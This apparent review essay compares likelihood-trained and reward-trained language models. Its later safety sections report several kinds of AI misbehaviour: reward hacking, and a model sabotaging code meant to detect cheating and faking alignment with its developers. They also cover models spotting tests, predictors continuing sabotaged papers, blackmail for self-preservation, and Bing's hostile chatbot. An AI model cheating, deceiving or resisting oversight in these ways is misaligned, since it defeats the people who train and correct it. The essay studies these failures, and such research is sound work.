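| Tülu, full recipe | −33.6 | −33.6 |
| Meta's tuned version | −50.1 | −38.0 |

SFT caused a substantial part of this loss. In hide and seek, the SFT version scored 45 points lower than the base model, more than half of the 85-point drop for the full recipe. In rock paper scissors, SFT accounted for about a third of the drop. So likelihood training also narrows a model's behaviour when the training text is a narrow set of demonstrations, and a developer who used SFT without rewards would keep only some of the base model's unpredictability.

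West and Potts asked people to compare four-line poems by three of the 70B models on everyday topics. The base model wrote the most original poem in all four contests but never the most pleasant one. One of its poems about coffee began "Adenosine wrapped in caffeine", while a tuned model opened with "Rich aroma fills the air". People tended to prefer pleasant poems (a correlation of 0.34), but originality had almost no relation to preference (−0.08). A reward based on such preferences would push a model towards pleasant poems.

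The test was small, with five poems per model in each contest, and it compared the best poems instead of typical ones. The base model's poems had the worst median rank for preference, between tenth and eleventh out of 15, although one of them won a contest. The model's advantage was that it occasionally produced a striking poem, which someone still had to pick out from the others.

### When a base model is the better choice

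A tuned model is usually the better choice for a person who asks one question and wants one good answer. A base model is more attractive when the user needs a realistic range of possibilities or an accurate estimate of uncertainty. For example, a novelist who wants unexpected ways to continue a chapter could sample dozens from a base model. The novelist, an editor or a tuned model could then pick the best one, which would add a judgement of quality without reducing the variety of the drafts.

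Base models are also useful alongside tuned ones, as the experiments on correcting GPT-4o's confidence show. Their advantage is less certain for simulating survey respondents, since a model that often fails to answer the question is a poor substitute for a participant. The case for using them to generate random numbers is weaker still, because ordinary software does this well. In a game or negotiation, a tuned model could work out how often to make each move, then use a random number generator to choose one.

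## Can an imitator do better than the people it imitates?

Likelihood training is a form of imitation learning, in which a model learns to act by copying recorded behaviour. An imitator can do worse than the people it copies, because its own mistakes lead it into situations they never had to handle. It may also be unable to do better than them. Reward-based fine-tuning is supposed to help with both problems, but researchers disagree about how much of a model's ability comes from it.

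### How mistakes build up

During likelihood training, the model predicts each token from text that people wrote, but when it generates a reply, it also predicts from its own earlier tokens. One odd token makes the context a little unlike the training data, which makes another odd token more likely.

In 2010 Ross and Bagnell worked out how bad this can get. Suppose a task takes $H$ steps and each step done wrong costs 1. In the situations an expert would reach, the imitator makes a mistake with probability $\varepsilon$ per step. In the worst case it never recovers from its first mistake. A first mistake at step $t$ has a probability of at most $\varepsilon$ and spoils all the $H-t+1$ steps that remain, so the expected extra cost is at most

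$$\sum_{t=1}^{H}\varepsilon\,(H-t+1)=\frac{\varepsilon H(H+1)}{2}\le \varepsilon H^2$$

An imitator that got back on track after every mistake would pay only $\varepsilon H$.

With $\varepsilon=0.001$ and $H=1{,}000$, the bound $\varepsilon H^2$ is 1,000, which is no use because a task of 1,000 steps can't have more than 1,000 spoiled steps. If the mistakes are independent, an imitator that never recovers spoils 368 steps on average, and one that recovers immediately spoils 1. For a task of 100 steps, the figures are 4.9 and 0.1. The imitator that never recovers therefore spoils about 75 times as many steps when the task is ten times as long.

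An imitator can learn to recover from mistakes if an expert shows it what to do in the situations it gets itself into. Foster, Block and Misra (2024) explain in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that the benefit depends on the most harm a single wrong action can do when the expert takes over afterwards. A writer can retract a false claim in the next sentence, so that harm is small and the total harm grows only in proportion to $H$. If one wrong action ruins everything, as when a program deletes the only copy of a file, corrections don't improve the bound. Reward-based fine-tuning provides no expert, but it trains the model on what it writes after a mistake.

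### When length stops mattering

Foster and colleagues also prove that errors don't have to build up this way. Their proof uses the chance that the imitator departs from the expert anywhere in the sequence, which is 63% in the 1,000-step example. Until the first departure, the two are in the same situation, so this chance is the same whether the expert or the imitator is in control. An error measured on the expert's recordings therefore also applies to the imitator's own attempts. The likelihood loss keeps this error small because the loss, summed over the steps, is the negative log-probability of the whole sequence.

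For an expert who always does the same thing in the same situation, the imitator's expected reward $J(\hat\pi)$ falls short of the expert's $J(\pi^\star)$ by at most

$$J(\pi^\star)-J(\hat\pi)\le \frac{8R\,\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

where $n$ is the number of demonstrations, $R$ the largest possible total reward, $|\Pi|$ the number of policies the imitator chooses among, and $\delta$ the probability that the guarantee fails. With 10,000 demonstrations, a million policies, $R=1$ and $\delta=0.05$, the shortfall is at most 0.014, for 10 steps or for 1,000.

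The result requires the total reward to stay bounded as the task gets longer, as it does when a reply gets a single score. If every step has its own reward, the shortfall grows with $H$, but not with $H^2$. The imitator must also use the same parameters at every step, as language models do, and one of its possible policies must match the expert exactly.

Human writers don't always continue the same text in the same way, and when an expert varies like this, halving the shortfall can take four times as many demonstrations instead of twice as many. If every step has its own reward, the number of demonstrations needed can again grow with $H^2$. Foster and colleagues prove that in the worst case, corrections from the expert wouldn't prevent this.

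In experiments by Foster and colleagues, imitators of a simulated walking robot and an Atari player did about as well relative to the expert on long tasks as on short ones. But in the test closest to language, where a network had to close a series of open brackets in the right order, the imitator fell further behind the expert as the series got longer. They attribute this to the task itself, since longer series need a more complicated expert.

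They also describe cases where practice helps for reasons unrelated to length. Suppose the expert's first step is very hard to copy, but a bad first step is easy to fix in the second. An imitator that has only recordings must learn the hard step, while one that gets corrections can learn the fix instead. Telling the learner how much each action is worth can help even more, but in their example only if the learner can try actions for itself. This resembles Swamy and colleagues' explanation of why reward models help, since in both cases the learner avoids copying something complicated.

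Li and colleagues claim that a model can improve on the $H^2$ bound without an expert, through reinforcement learning on a reward derived from its own likelihoods. Here $\varepsilon$ now means the largest error in log-probability for any token in any context. They bound the imitator's shortfall by a multiple of $\varepsilon H^2$ before reinforcement learning and by $2\alpha\varepsilon H$ after it, where $\alpha$ is the temperature in their model of the expert. With $\varepsilon=0.001$, $H=1{,}000$ and $\alpha=1$, the bound falls from roughly 1,000 to 2.

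But these are upper limits, and the real gap between the two models may be much smaller. Standard inequalities show that an imitator with errors this small falls short by at most about 16 out of 1,000, even before any reinforcement learning. Li and colleagues' proof requires perfect optimisation as well as near-optimal writers. It gives little reason to expect that a model can fix its accumulated mistakes without outside information.

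### Treating its own words as evidence

Foster and colleagues assume that the expert acts only on information the imitator can also see. But people usually know things that aren't in the text they write. For example, a doctor who writes "no known allergies" in a patient's notes has normally asked the patient. A model that has read many such notes may write the phrase because it is common, then continue as though someone had asked, perhaps by prescribing penicillin.

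In the simplest example in *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021), one box holds a prize and another holds a frog. The expert knows where the prize is and always opens the right box. A model trained on recordings of the expert correctly learns that whoever opens a box in them finds a prize. When the model has to choose, it doesn't know where the prize is, so it picks a box at random. It then predicts a prize with certainty, although the true chance is 50%. The paper calls this error self-delusion.

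A second example, with five slot machines, shows how the mistake can persist. The best machine pays out 75% of the time and each of the others 25%. The expert knows which machine is best and plays it 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. The model initially assigns each machine a 20% probability of being the best.

Suppose the model plays machine 3 and wins nothing. Only the result should change its estimate. A bad machine is three times as likely to pay nothing as the best one, so the probability that machine 3 is best should fall to 8%. But a model that predicts the next step of an expert's recording also treats its own choice as evidence, because an expert is six times as likely to play a machine if it is the best one. The choice multiplies the odds by 6 and the loss divides them by 3, so the probability rises to 33%. After five straight losses on machine 3, it reaches 89%, when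 it should be about 0.1%.

Ortega and colleagues simulated three series of 20 rounds with each calculation, and machine 1 was the best machine. When the model counted its own choices as evidence, it settled on a wrong machine in two of the three series. In one of those, it played machine 3 in 19 rounds and won only five times. With the correct calculation, it ended up playing mostly machine 1 in all three series.

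The correct calculation treats the model's own past actions as interventions, meaning changes made from outside, which carry no information about what the expert knew. In causal notation, it uses $P(\theta\mid \mathrm{do}(a),o)$ instead of $P(\theta\mid a,o)$, where $\theta$ is the hidden fact, $a$ the action and $o$ the result. A language model would therefore treat the user's words as evidence about $\theta$ but not its own, a distinction that ordinary next-token prediction does not make.

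More data of the same kind wouldn't help, because the prediction is correct for text that experts wrote. The recordings also can't show what to do instead, because the rest of a recording no longer applies once the model makes a different choice. Another recording that begins with the model's choice may come from an expert who knew something different. Ortega and colleagues propose having an expert who knows the hidden fact watch the model act, and training the model on what that expert would have done at each step.

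The problem almost disappears when the context already contains what the expert knew. If the patient's answers are in the prompt, the model can rely on them instead of its own earlier sentences. Ortega and colleagues' language example is an imagined chat in which a fast-food assistant keeps insisting that cheeseburgers are on the menu, so it doesn't show how often the problem occurs in practice. They also warn that if model-written text ends up in later training data, it will confirm the model's delusions.

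### Chess players and the wisdom of the crowd

In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) tested whether an imitator can do better than the people it imitates. They trained three models, each with 50 million parameters, to predict the text of online chess games character by character, without giving them the board or the rules. The first model trained only on games between players rated up to 1000, the second up to 1300 and the third up to 1500. They then rated each model by having it play 300 games against the chess program Stockfish, set at three strengths.

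The results depended on the temperature, a setting that makes likely tokens even more likely when lowered. Close to zero, a model almost always outputs the most likely token. At a temperature of 0.001, the models with limits of 1000 and 1300 both played at around 1500, well above anyone in their training data. The model with a limit of 1500 didn't exceed its limit.

In Zhang and colleagues' theory, every expert faces the same positions, so a perfect model's distribution is the average of the experts' distributions. With plain sampling, the model's expected reward is therefore the average of theirs, which can't exceed the best expert's.

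An imitator that always chooses the most likely move can do better than the players it imitates, because its choice works like a majority vote. Suppose every position has ten legal moves, one of them best. Three players each know the best move in a different third of positions and choose at random elsewhere. In any position, averaging the three players' probabilities gives 0.40 for the best move and about 0.07 for each other move. The most likely move is therefore always the best one, while each player finds the best move only 40% of the time.

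The measurements fit this account. For the model with a limit of 1000, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the estimated chance of winning by 2.15 percentage points per move on average, and by more than 5 in some positions. The share of moves that matched Stockfish's first choice rose from 22.6% to 29.6%. The gain came mostly from a small number of positions, as we'd expect if the vote mainly prevents blunders.

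A vote can remove only mistakes that differ from player to player. Zhang and colleagues found less variety in the moves of the group rated up to 1500, which may be why the model trained on their games didn't play better than they did. A vote among the writers in the earlier health example would keep the popular error. Zhang and colleagues say their results are not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond a human expert. A rating of 1500 is far below the ratings of the best human players.

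### Predicting a text can be harder than writing it

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, has argued that predicting text can take more skill than writing it. Someone can write "8,633 = 89 × 97" by multiplying two primes, but a model that has read only "8,633 =" has to factor the number to predict the rest. With much larger primes, the line would still be easy to write, but no known method could predict the factors in a reasonable time. Similarly, a chemist can report the result of an experiment after seeing it, but a model would have to know enough chemistry to predict the result without the experiment.

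The argument is right that the loss keeps falling as a model gets better at such predictions, even past human level. But it doesn't show that training will produce a model that good. A few lines of factored numbers contribute almost nothing to the average loss, so a model can lower its loss much more by improving on ordinary text.

A model also doesn't necessarily use its predictive skill in what it writes. A perfect model of weak chess players would need to know which blunders each kind of player makes, and that might require understanding chess better than they do. But when sampled, it would still play like them. Someone would have to use a prompt, a different way of sampling or a reward to get better play from it.

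### Does a reward add abilities?

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025), by Yue and colleagues, tests whether rewards from automatic checks teach a model to solve new problems. It measures pass@$k$, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ per attempt, pass@$k$ is $1-(1-p)^k$.

Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 10% of the time. After reward training, it solves the first 90% of the time and never solves the second. With one attempt per problem, the trained model's average success rate is 45%, compared with 10% for the base model. With 100 attempts per problem, the base model will almost certainly solve both, while the trained model will still solve only the first.

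Yue and colleagues found a pattern like this across several families of models, training algorithms and types of problem. The reward-trained models did better than the base models with one or a few attempts but worse with many. The base models could already produce the reasoning that the reward-trained models used. By contrast, distillation, a form of imitation that trains a model on a stronger model's outputs, did introduce new ways of reasoning.

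A model given many attempts can also find the right answer by luck. If the answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, random guessing would find it within 1,000 attempts 63% of the time. Lucky guesses are unlikely to explain the whole result, since Yue and colleagues' tests include programming, where they are much rarer. But a user who can't check the answers has little use for a model that is right once in 1,000 attempts.

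*Reasoning with Sampling* (2025), by Karan and Du, describes a way to get better answers from a base model without any training. They sample whole replies from the power distribution, which raises each reply's probability $q(y\mid x)$ to the exponent $\alpha$ and rescales the results to add up to one. Lowering the temperature, by contrast, acts on one token at a time. A follow-up, *Reasoning with Sampling: Cutting at Decision Points* (2026), explains that the power distribution favours tokens that lead to a few very likely continuations over tokens that lead to many less likely ones.

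For example, suppose one opening token leads to a single reply with probability 0.4, and another leads to six different replies with probability 0.1 each. Always taking the most likely token selects the second opening, because its total probability is 0.6. Raising each reply's probability to the power $\alpha=4$ gives the first opening a weight of $0.4^4=0.0256$ and the second $6\times0.1^4=0.0006$, so sampling with these weights selects the first 98% of the time.

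Sampling from this distribution exactly isn't practical, so Karan and Du approximate it by repeatedly revising the text as it is generated. They report that a single answer sampled this way is about as good as one from a leading reinforcement learning method, and sometimes better. *Power-SMC* (2026) approximates the same distribution 7 to 40 times faster, and did at least as well as the original sampler in 13 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark.

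The method needs no outside information because it is equivalent to reward training with the model's own log-probability as the reward. With a KL penalty coefficient of $\beta=1/3$, the formula for that training gives exactly $q^4$. Like fine-tuning on the endogenous reward, the method therefore helps only when likely answers are good answers. In the health example, if only two replies were possible, it would raise the share of answers with the popular error from 60% to 84%.

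On harder mathematics the gain may be small. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) tried Karan and Du's sampler on Qwen3-4B-Base with problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition:

| Problems | Most likely token each time | Ordinary sampling | Power sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 13.3% | 9.6% | 13.8% |
| AIME 2022–2024 | 11.1% | 10.0% | 10.0% |

Power sampling was no better than always taking the most likely token. It also raised the share of replies with no final answer from 12.2% to 22.4%, and the share that ended in repetition from 6.7% to 13.1%. The test covered one small model and limited the length of replies, so it doesn't refute the earlier results. The paper's subtitle describes what reinforcement learning adds as "A Few Decisions the Base Model Would Not Make".

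Other researchers claim that reward training can go further. In *ProRL* (2025), Liu and colleagues trained models with reinforcement learning for much longer than usual, and report that these models solved problems that the base models failed to solve no matter how many attempts they had. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also disputes Yue and colleagues' conclusion.

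ProRL's graphs stop at 256 attempts, and failing 256 times doesn't prove that a model lacks the ability to solve a problem. Suppose a problem takes 20 correct steps and the base model gets each one right 10% of the time. Its chance of solving the problem is $10^{-20}$, so nobody would ever see it succeed. If training raises the chance per step to 95%, the model solves the problem 36% of the time, even though the base model could already do each step some of the time.

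Whether that counts as a new ability depends partly on the definition. A softmax gives every token some probability, so a base model could in principle produce any text, including the solution to every problem. Saying that a solution was already in the base model's distribution therefore means little unless we also say how likely it was.

### Counting bits of selection

According to a July 2026 post on an AI safety forum, language models still get most of their abilities from imitation, even though developers now spend heavily on reinforcement learning with rewards from automatic checks. In its hypothetical example, random text would accomplish a task with a probability of $10^{-100}$. Imitation raises that to 0.1%, and reinforcement learning then raises it to 90%. If each doubling of the probability counts as one bit, imitation supplied 322 bits and reinforcement learning about 10.

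These numbers are made up, but some evidence supports the argument. A base model learns something from every token, while reinforcement learning with a simple pass or fail gives at most one bit for an attempt that may run to thousands of tokens. On one rough estimate, a developer who used half of all training computation on reinforcement learning might get only 0.01% of the information from it. Models also still reason mostly in readable language. They presumably learned this from human text, because a reward that depends only on the final answer doesn't directly favour readable reasoning.

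Several replies object that bits aren't equally important. A model may use many bits to store which pastry a particular bakery is known for, and few to store a general method of reasoning. The count also depends on the starting point, since much of the 322 bits would go toward making the text grammatical and on topic, and a useless answer can be both. The 10 bits that raise the success rate from one in 1,000 to nine in ten may matter most to a user.

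Another objection is that if reinforcement learning contributes so little, it is unclear why companies would devote perhaps 20% of their training computation to it. The usual answer is that further pretraining brings diminishing returns and mostly teaches things customers don't pay for. Reinforcement learning provides less information, but that information is about what customers do pay for.

It can also be hard to tell whether imitation or reinforcement learning produced an improvement. A developer might give a model hints until it solves a problem, then train it on the solution with the hints removed. That last step uses the ordinary likelihood loss, but what the model copies depends on a person's hints and an automatic check. In the forum argument, copying another company's reward-trained model counts as reinforcement learning because the reasoning came from reward training.

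Its author accepts that the experiments on base models are dated and used open models, so they may be weak evidence about the leading systems of 2026. Reinforcement learning has added far more elsewhere. AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself, far surpassed the version of Stockfish that was then a champion chess program, while Zhang and colleagues' imitators reached a rating of about 1500. The forum argument is that training for language models doesn't yet build up knowledge in this way. Mathematicians could follow a recent AI result on the unit distance conjecture, a problem in geometry, using concepts they already had. One commenter pointed out in reply that human discoveries also mostly rearrange familiar concepts.

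## Is a likelihood-trained model safer than a reward-trained one?

A developer might accept a less capable model if it were safer, and some researchers think a model trained only to predict text would be safer. They mainly worry about future systems doing work that people can't check, and much of the debate is therefore reasoning about models nobody has built. There is more direct evidence on reward hacking, getting a high score in a way that defeats the score's purpose.

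### Why prediction may be the easiest goal to instil

Training selects a model by its results, and models with different aims can produce the same results. Suppose a developer rewards a model for answers that labellers like. The model may end up trying to help, trying to please the labellers, or pursuing some unrelated aim and pleasing them only so that the developer won't change it. All three earn the same reward while the labellers are checking. Inner alignment means that a trained model pursues the objective its developer trained it on, while outer alignment means that the objective is a good one.

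*Conditioning Predictive Models* argues that inner alignment is easier for prediction than for any other objective known to its authors, because prediction is such a simple objective. "Predict what comes next" can be specified without describing human values, while "be helpful" requires a long description of them. If training tends to find simple mechanisms, it should be more likely to find one that just predicts.

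The predictor also has to be myopic, meaning that it makes each prediction as accurate as it can and never writes something odd now to make later text easier to predict. Likelihood training encourages this because it scores each token against existing text. Reward-based fine-tuning usually scores whole replies, so it makes early tokens more likely when they lead to a high-scoring reply.

Nobody has measured how often training produces a pure predictor. The paper lists other things a language model could be, including a loose collection of heuristics and a deceptive agent trying to gain power. Any of these could have the same loss as a pure predictor. According to the paper, if all we know about a model is that it was trained to predict, it could do anything in a situation unlike its training data. Balcells and colleagues' finding that models track the hidden state behind a sequence fits the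 idea of a predictor, but it doesn't rule out the alternatives.

### Copying people or searching for results

Suppose we give a predictor the start of a story about someone who needs a lot of paperclips. It will probably continue with a trip to an office supplies shop, because that is what usually happens. A system that searches for whatever yields the most paperclips does not favor ordinary actions in this way.

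The forum argument about bits of selection is part of a broader case built on this contrast. It holds that only two methods are known to let an AI do difficult things, copying people and searching for actions that lead to a result. A search isn't constrained by any limit left out of the score. Rewarding a system for making people happy could lead it to drug them, and penalising it for lying could teach it to avoid getting caught. A model that copies people also picks up their scruples, since most writers aren't ruthless. On this view, today's assistants get much of their decency from human text, and reward training gradually dilutes it.

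One objection is that people pursue goals too, and most of them aren't ruthless. The reply is that evolution gave people social instincts, and nobody yet knows how to write a reward function that would do the same for a machine. Critics also point to the chess computer Deep Blue, which gave no weight to anything but winning yet never tried to cheat, because its calculations covered only the board. That may be true of any narrow system, but the argument is about systems that could run a company for years, which would have to take almost everything into account.

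A more practical objection is that developers can reward good conduct as well as results. Other AI systems could look for deception, and overseers can read everything a model writes and test it in invented situations. If cheating rarely works and the penalty for getting caught is high, a model may earn more reward by being honest. But a capable model might recognise when someone is testing it, and a model trained hard against a fixed judge tends to learn to exploit the judge's mistakes. Neither side has the data to settle this, because it would have to come from more capable systems.

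Nobody knows how quickly the decency would fade, either. Even if reward training supplies only a tiny share of the information in a model, that share may be enough to specify the model's goals. The author accepts that current models are only sometimes ruthless, but sees it as a bad sign that a comparatively small amount of reward training has already caused such problems.

Training a model to have a good character may not be enough to prevent this. The method relies on a link in human writing between saying one is honest and behaving honestly. If people in that writing always lied after promising to be honest, teaching a model to describe itself as honest would make it lie. The link may also weaken if later training moves the model far from the original text. But one participant in the discussion thinks it more likely than not that early character training, kept up during later training,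 would produce AIs that behave well. Both views are judgements about future training methods.

Even if imitation is safer, it may not produce the abilities companies want. The argument for this is a thought experiment in which millions of AIs spend thousands of years in a sealed box, trying to invent new sciences as humanity did. They would have to decide which of their own ideas to learn from. If they kept whatever seemed right, errors could build up. If they kept what worked, the test of what works would become an objective, and over the centuries the influence of human text would disappear. Critics reply that a sufficiently reasonable model might notice and correct its own systematic mistakes, and so become wiser by learning from its own ideas. No such system exists, and neither side has described one in enough detail to test.

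### Models that learned to cheat

Reward hacking is much older than chatbots. In an example DeepMind described in 2020, researchers wanted a simulated robot arm to put a red block on a blue one, and rewarded it for raising the bottom face of the red block. The arm turned the red block upside down, which raised that face without stacking the blocks.

That failure did not spread beyond one task. Anthropic's *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (November 2025) tested whether learning to cheat changes how a language model behaves elsewhere. The team taught a pretrained model about ways to cheat on programming tasks, partly through synthetic documents. They then trained it with rewards on real coding tasks from Anthropic's own training, choosing ones where the cheats worked.

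The model learned to cheat, as expected. It also began to do things the tasks had never rewarded, such as cooperating with malicious users and pretending to share its developers' aims. When the team asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of runs. Training on human feedback made it behave well in ordinary chats, but it still misbehaved when it acted as an agent.

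This is the best experimental support for the view that reward training can make a model broadly worse, but another result from the study complicates that reading. When the prompt during training said that cheating was acceptable, the model still learned to cheat, but most of the wider misbehaviour disappeared. The reward was the same in both cases, but the prompt changed what cheating implied about the character doing it. The model had presumably learned those implications from human text.

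Likelihood training can cause the same kind of spread. Betley and colleagues produced broad misalignment by fine-tuning models on examples of insecure code, without any reward. Reward training differs in that a model can discover a cheat and have it reinforced even if no one put an example in the data. The model in Anthropic's experiment had read about the cheats beforehand, so the experiment doesn't show how often models discover them without help.

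### Who is the model predicting?

Copying people is safe only if the model copies the right people, and a prompt doesn't fully control whom it copies. *Conditioning Predictive Models* explains the problem by comparing the training data to footage from a camera. Suppose a diamond is kept in a vault, and a model predicts what the vault's security camera will show. A thief could steal the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the lens. The model would correctly predict an image of a diamond, but we couldn't tell from the prediction whether the diamond was still there.

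A language model's "camera" is the whole process that turns events into web pages and web pages into training data. A developer can condition the model only on what this camera could record. For example, the developer can condition on an article that carries a trustworthy scientist's name, but not on that scientist having written it. Including web addresses and dates in the training data would help, though people can fake those too.

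A prompt can also imply more than its author meant. Suppose someone writes in a prompt that a man has left the San Francisco Bay Area. A model that knows little about him may infer that he is going home to his family, while one that knows he grew up there may infer that there has been an earthquake. Similarly, a careful prompt for AI safety research could lead a model to imagine a world where something has gone wrong, because people would need such research most then.

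The most serious version of this problem is that the likely author may be another AI. Suppose AIs write 1% of research papers, and 1 in 100 of their papers is brilliant, compared with 1 in 100,000 human papers. If a paper opens brilliantly, there is then a 91% chance that an AI wrote it. If one in ten such AIs deliberately hides a flaw in its paper, a perfect predictor would continue with a sabotaged paper about 9% of the time. If AIs write 10% of papers, the chance of an AI author rises to 99%. So both the growth of AI-written text and a request for better work make the model more likely to predict what an AI would write, whether or not the user realises it.

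*Conditioning Predictive Models* describes problems of this kind as potentially fatal, but argues that developers could avoid many of them by conditioning the model on human authors. According to the paper, this should work for tasks at or slightly above human level, where a human author is still believable. Beyond that, the quality of the work would contradict the prompt's claim that a human wrote it. The same caution applies to a model that reasons in writing before it answers, because trusting the reasoning means trusting whoever the model is predicting at each step.

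These numbers are invented, and nobody has shown a current model sabotaging research because it was predicting a treacherous AI. But there is evidence for a milder version of this problem. Tice and colleagues found that removing most discussion of AI from the training text made base models choose fewer misaligned actions.

Another risk, which Bengio and colleagues (2025) describe in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, is that a system trained to imitate people may inherit their drive to preserve themselves and their willingness to deceive. Kutasov and colleagues' blackmail test offers some evidence for this, because their model usually resorted to blackmail when its training left out the documents about good behaviour. The model may have been imitating either AIs in films or people who defend themselves, and the test doesn't show which.

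Supporters of imitation can reply that human failings are familiar and usually come with a conscience. But most people also have limited power, and the history of rulers with almost unlimited power isn't reassuring. Bengio and colleagues propose a different kind of predictor called Scientist AI. One part would develop theories to explain what it observes, and another would use them to answer questions and state how uncertain it is. The system would have no goals of its own and wouldn't play a character. It would keep the limited aim of prediction without imitating people, but as a design for a powerful system it is still a proposal.

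### Forecasts that bring themselves about

A prediction can change what it predicts. Suppose a trusted model publishes the probability of a run on a bank. If it publishes 10%, few customers worry and the true probability is 10%. If it publishes 99%, customers rush to withdraw their money and the true probability is 99%. Both forecasts are calibrated, so accuracy alone doesn't determine which one the model should give.

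The expected loss is 0.33 nats for the first forecast and 0.06 for the second, because a near-certain event is easier to predict. A model that took its own influence into account to minimise its loss would therefore cause the run. A myopic model wouldn't do this deliberately, but it still has to output a number, and it might output the harmful one.

One proposed solution is to train and score the model only on text that its outputs couldn't have affected, such as text written before the model existed. Training then never rewards the model for influencing the world. This rules out training on human feedback, since people give it in response to the model's outputs. The model may also be worse at predicting a future in which everyone uses it. And once developers train later models on a web that includes earlier models' output, the training text is no longer independent of those earlier models.

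Nobody has observed a language model causing events to improve its own loss. However, a chatbot that searches the web can read what people have written about it. If users post its strangest replies and it retrieves those posts when someone asks about it, its prompt will describe it as strange, and the likely continuation is more strange behaviour. Some observers suspected that this happened to Microsoft's Bing chatbot.

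### What the Bing chatbot shows

In February 2023, Microsoft released Bing Chat, known internally as Sydney, which ran on an early version of GPT-4. Within days, *Bing Chat is blatantly, aggressively misaligned* (2023) had collected examples of its hostile replies and judged them worse than anything users had tricked ChatGPT into writing. In the forum argument, Sydney is an example of a model trained without any reinforcement learning. On that account, it was badly misaligned, but in a recognisably human way rather than through the single-minded pursuit of a score.

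The claim that Sydney had no reinforcement learning started as an outsider's inference. ChatGPT had been public for less than three months, which left Microsoft little time to build its own reward-training system. Sydney also repeated itself and drifted further off course as conversations went on, as base models tend to. When Microsoft described its safety work, it mentioned fine-tuning and classifiers but not rewards. *The Wall Street Journal* later reported that OpenAI had warned Microsoft that the model needed more training to reduce inaccurate and bizarre responses. That fits the inference, but the *Journal* didn't specify what kind of training was missing.

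Other evidence suggests that Bing's chat model did have reward training. *The New Yorker* reported in 2023 that Microsoft had used reinforcement learning from human feedback, with hundreds of workers choosing between pairs of answers. This may have happened after the embarrassing launch. On 1 March 2023 Mikhail Parakhin, who led the Bing team, wrote that its new chat modes used "differently fine-tuned and RLHFed models", so some version had been trained this way by then. The February version plausibly had no reward training, but this is unconfirmed.

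Even if the claim is true, Sydney wasn't a plain copy of human text. In an April 2026 interview with Latent Space, Parakhin said that his team had worked hard to shape its personality. They wanted it to be polite but slightly edgy, because they had found that this draws people in, so some of the character that alarmed people in 2023 was deliberate. Users had already complained of gaslighting by the first version, which Microsoft built on a model it had developed with Nvidia and released in India.

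Parakhin's explanation at the time for the worst exchanges fits likelihood training well. In long conversations, the model lost track of who had said what. If the text so far was an argument, the most likely continuation was more argument. Microsoft responded by limiting conversations, at one point to five turns.

If Sydney had only likelihood training, it shows that such a model can be hostile to the people it is supposed to help. If it also had reward training, we can learn little from it about pure imitators. Sydney also did limited harm because it could only search and write, so it is weak evidence about how an imitator would behave with access to a company's computers.

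### An imitator that asks when it is unsure

A formal guarantee would be more useful than examples, and Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove one in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2022) for an imitator that can ask the person it is copying to take over. The guarantee covers worlds that never reset, where a single mistake could change everything that follows.

The imitator keeps many hypotheses about how the person acts and uses Bayes' rule to update their weights. At every step, it gives each action the lowest probability that any still-plausible hypothesis gives it. These minimum probabilities usually add up to less than one. With the remaining probability, the imitator asks the person to act.

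For example, suppose an imitator is managing a woman's files, and two hypotheses about what she would do with an old folder are still plausible. Under the first, she would archive it with probability 0.9 and delete it with probability 0.1. Under the second, she would archive it with probability 0.7 and leave it alone with probability 0.3. The minimum probability is 0.7 for archiving and zero for the other two actions, so the imitator archives the folder 70% of the time and asks her the other 30%. It never deletes the folder on its own, because under the second hypothesis she never would.

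As long as the true hypothesis is among the plausible ones, the imitator can't give any action a higher probability than the person does. Counting the steps where she takes over, an action can be at most $1+q_t$ times as likely as if she had been acting throughout, where $q_t$ is the probability of asking at step $t$. Multiplying these factors over a whole run gives a simple version of the guarantee:

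$$P_{\text{imitator}}(E)\le e^{Q}\,P_{\text{person}}(E)+\frac{a}{w}$$

Here $E$ is any event we want to avoid and $Q$ is the maximum sum of the probabilities of asking. The imitator discards hypotheses whose weight falls below $a$, and the second term covers the risk that it discards the true one, which starts with weight $w$. Suppose the person would cause a disaster once in a million runs, $Q$ is 3, $w$ is one in a thousand and $a$ is one in a billion. The imitator then causes the disaster in at most about 21 in a million runs.

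A lower $a$ makes the imitator less likely to discard the true hypothesis, but it also retains more hypotheses, so the imitator asks for help more often and $Q$ rises. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that these requests become rarer as the imitator learns.

The guarantee depends on strong conditions. The person's actual way of acting must be among the hypotheses from the start, the imitator must do the Bayesian calculation exactly, and the person must be available whenever the imitator queries her. The guarantee also covers only events that she would rarely cause, so an imitator of a careless person can be just as careless.

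An ordinary language model doesn't meet these conditions. Likelihood training produces one set of parameters, and its predictions average over the possible authors instead of taking the minimum. In the example, if the two hypotheses were equally plausible, an ordinary imitator would delete the folder 5% of the time. It also has no one to ask, and its corpus includes many people whom nobody would want a powerful system to imitate. The theorem therefore supports building a new kind of cautious imitator, but gives little assurance about the base models companies train today.

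### How close is close enough?

Most developers train on a reward but add a KL penalty for moving away from the starting model. They hope to get the benefits of the reward while keeping the model's behavior within the range of what people would do.

There is evidence that keeping a reward-trained model close to its starting point helps. When Stiennon and colleagues weakened the KL penalty, their summarising model moved further from its starting point and the predicted scores kept rising, but labellers eventually liked the summaries less. *Conditioning Predictive Models* treats reward training with a KL penalty as a way of conditioning a predictor, so the possible benefits it describes for careful conditioning could extend to some tuned models.

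But even a small KL divergence allows large changes in rare behaviour. Suppose the starting model does something terrible one time in a million. A tuned model with a divergence of only 1 nat could do it almost 10% of the time. Doing it every time would require a divergence of 13.8 nats. Over a reply of 1,000 tokens, that averages only 0.014 nats per token, which a developer monitoring the average could easily miss.

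*RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) describes a deeper problem with the KL penalty. The title is the instruction that the penalty is supposed to express. But the penalty compares the tuned model with an imitation of a trusted person, not with the person herself, and the imitation is uncertain about what she would do in unfamiliar situations.

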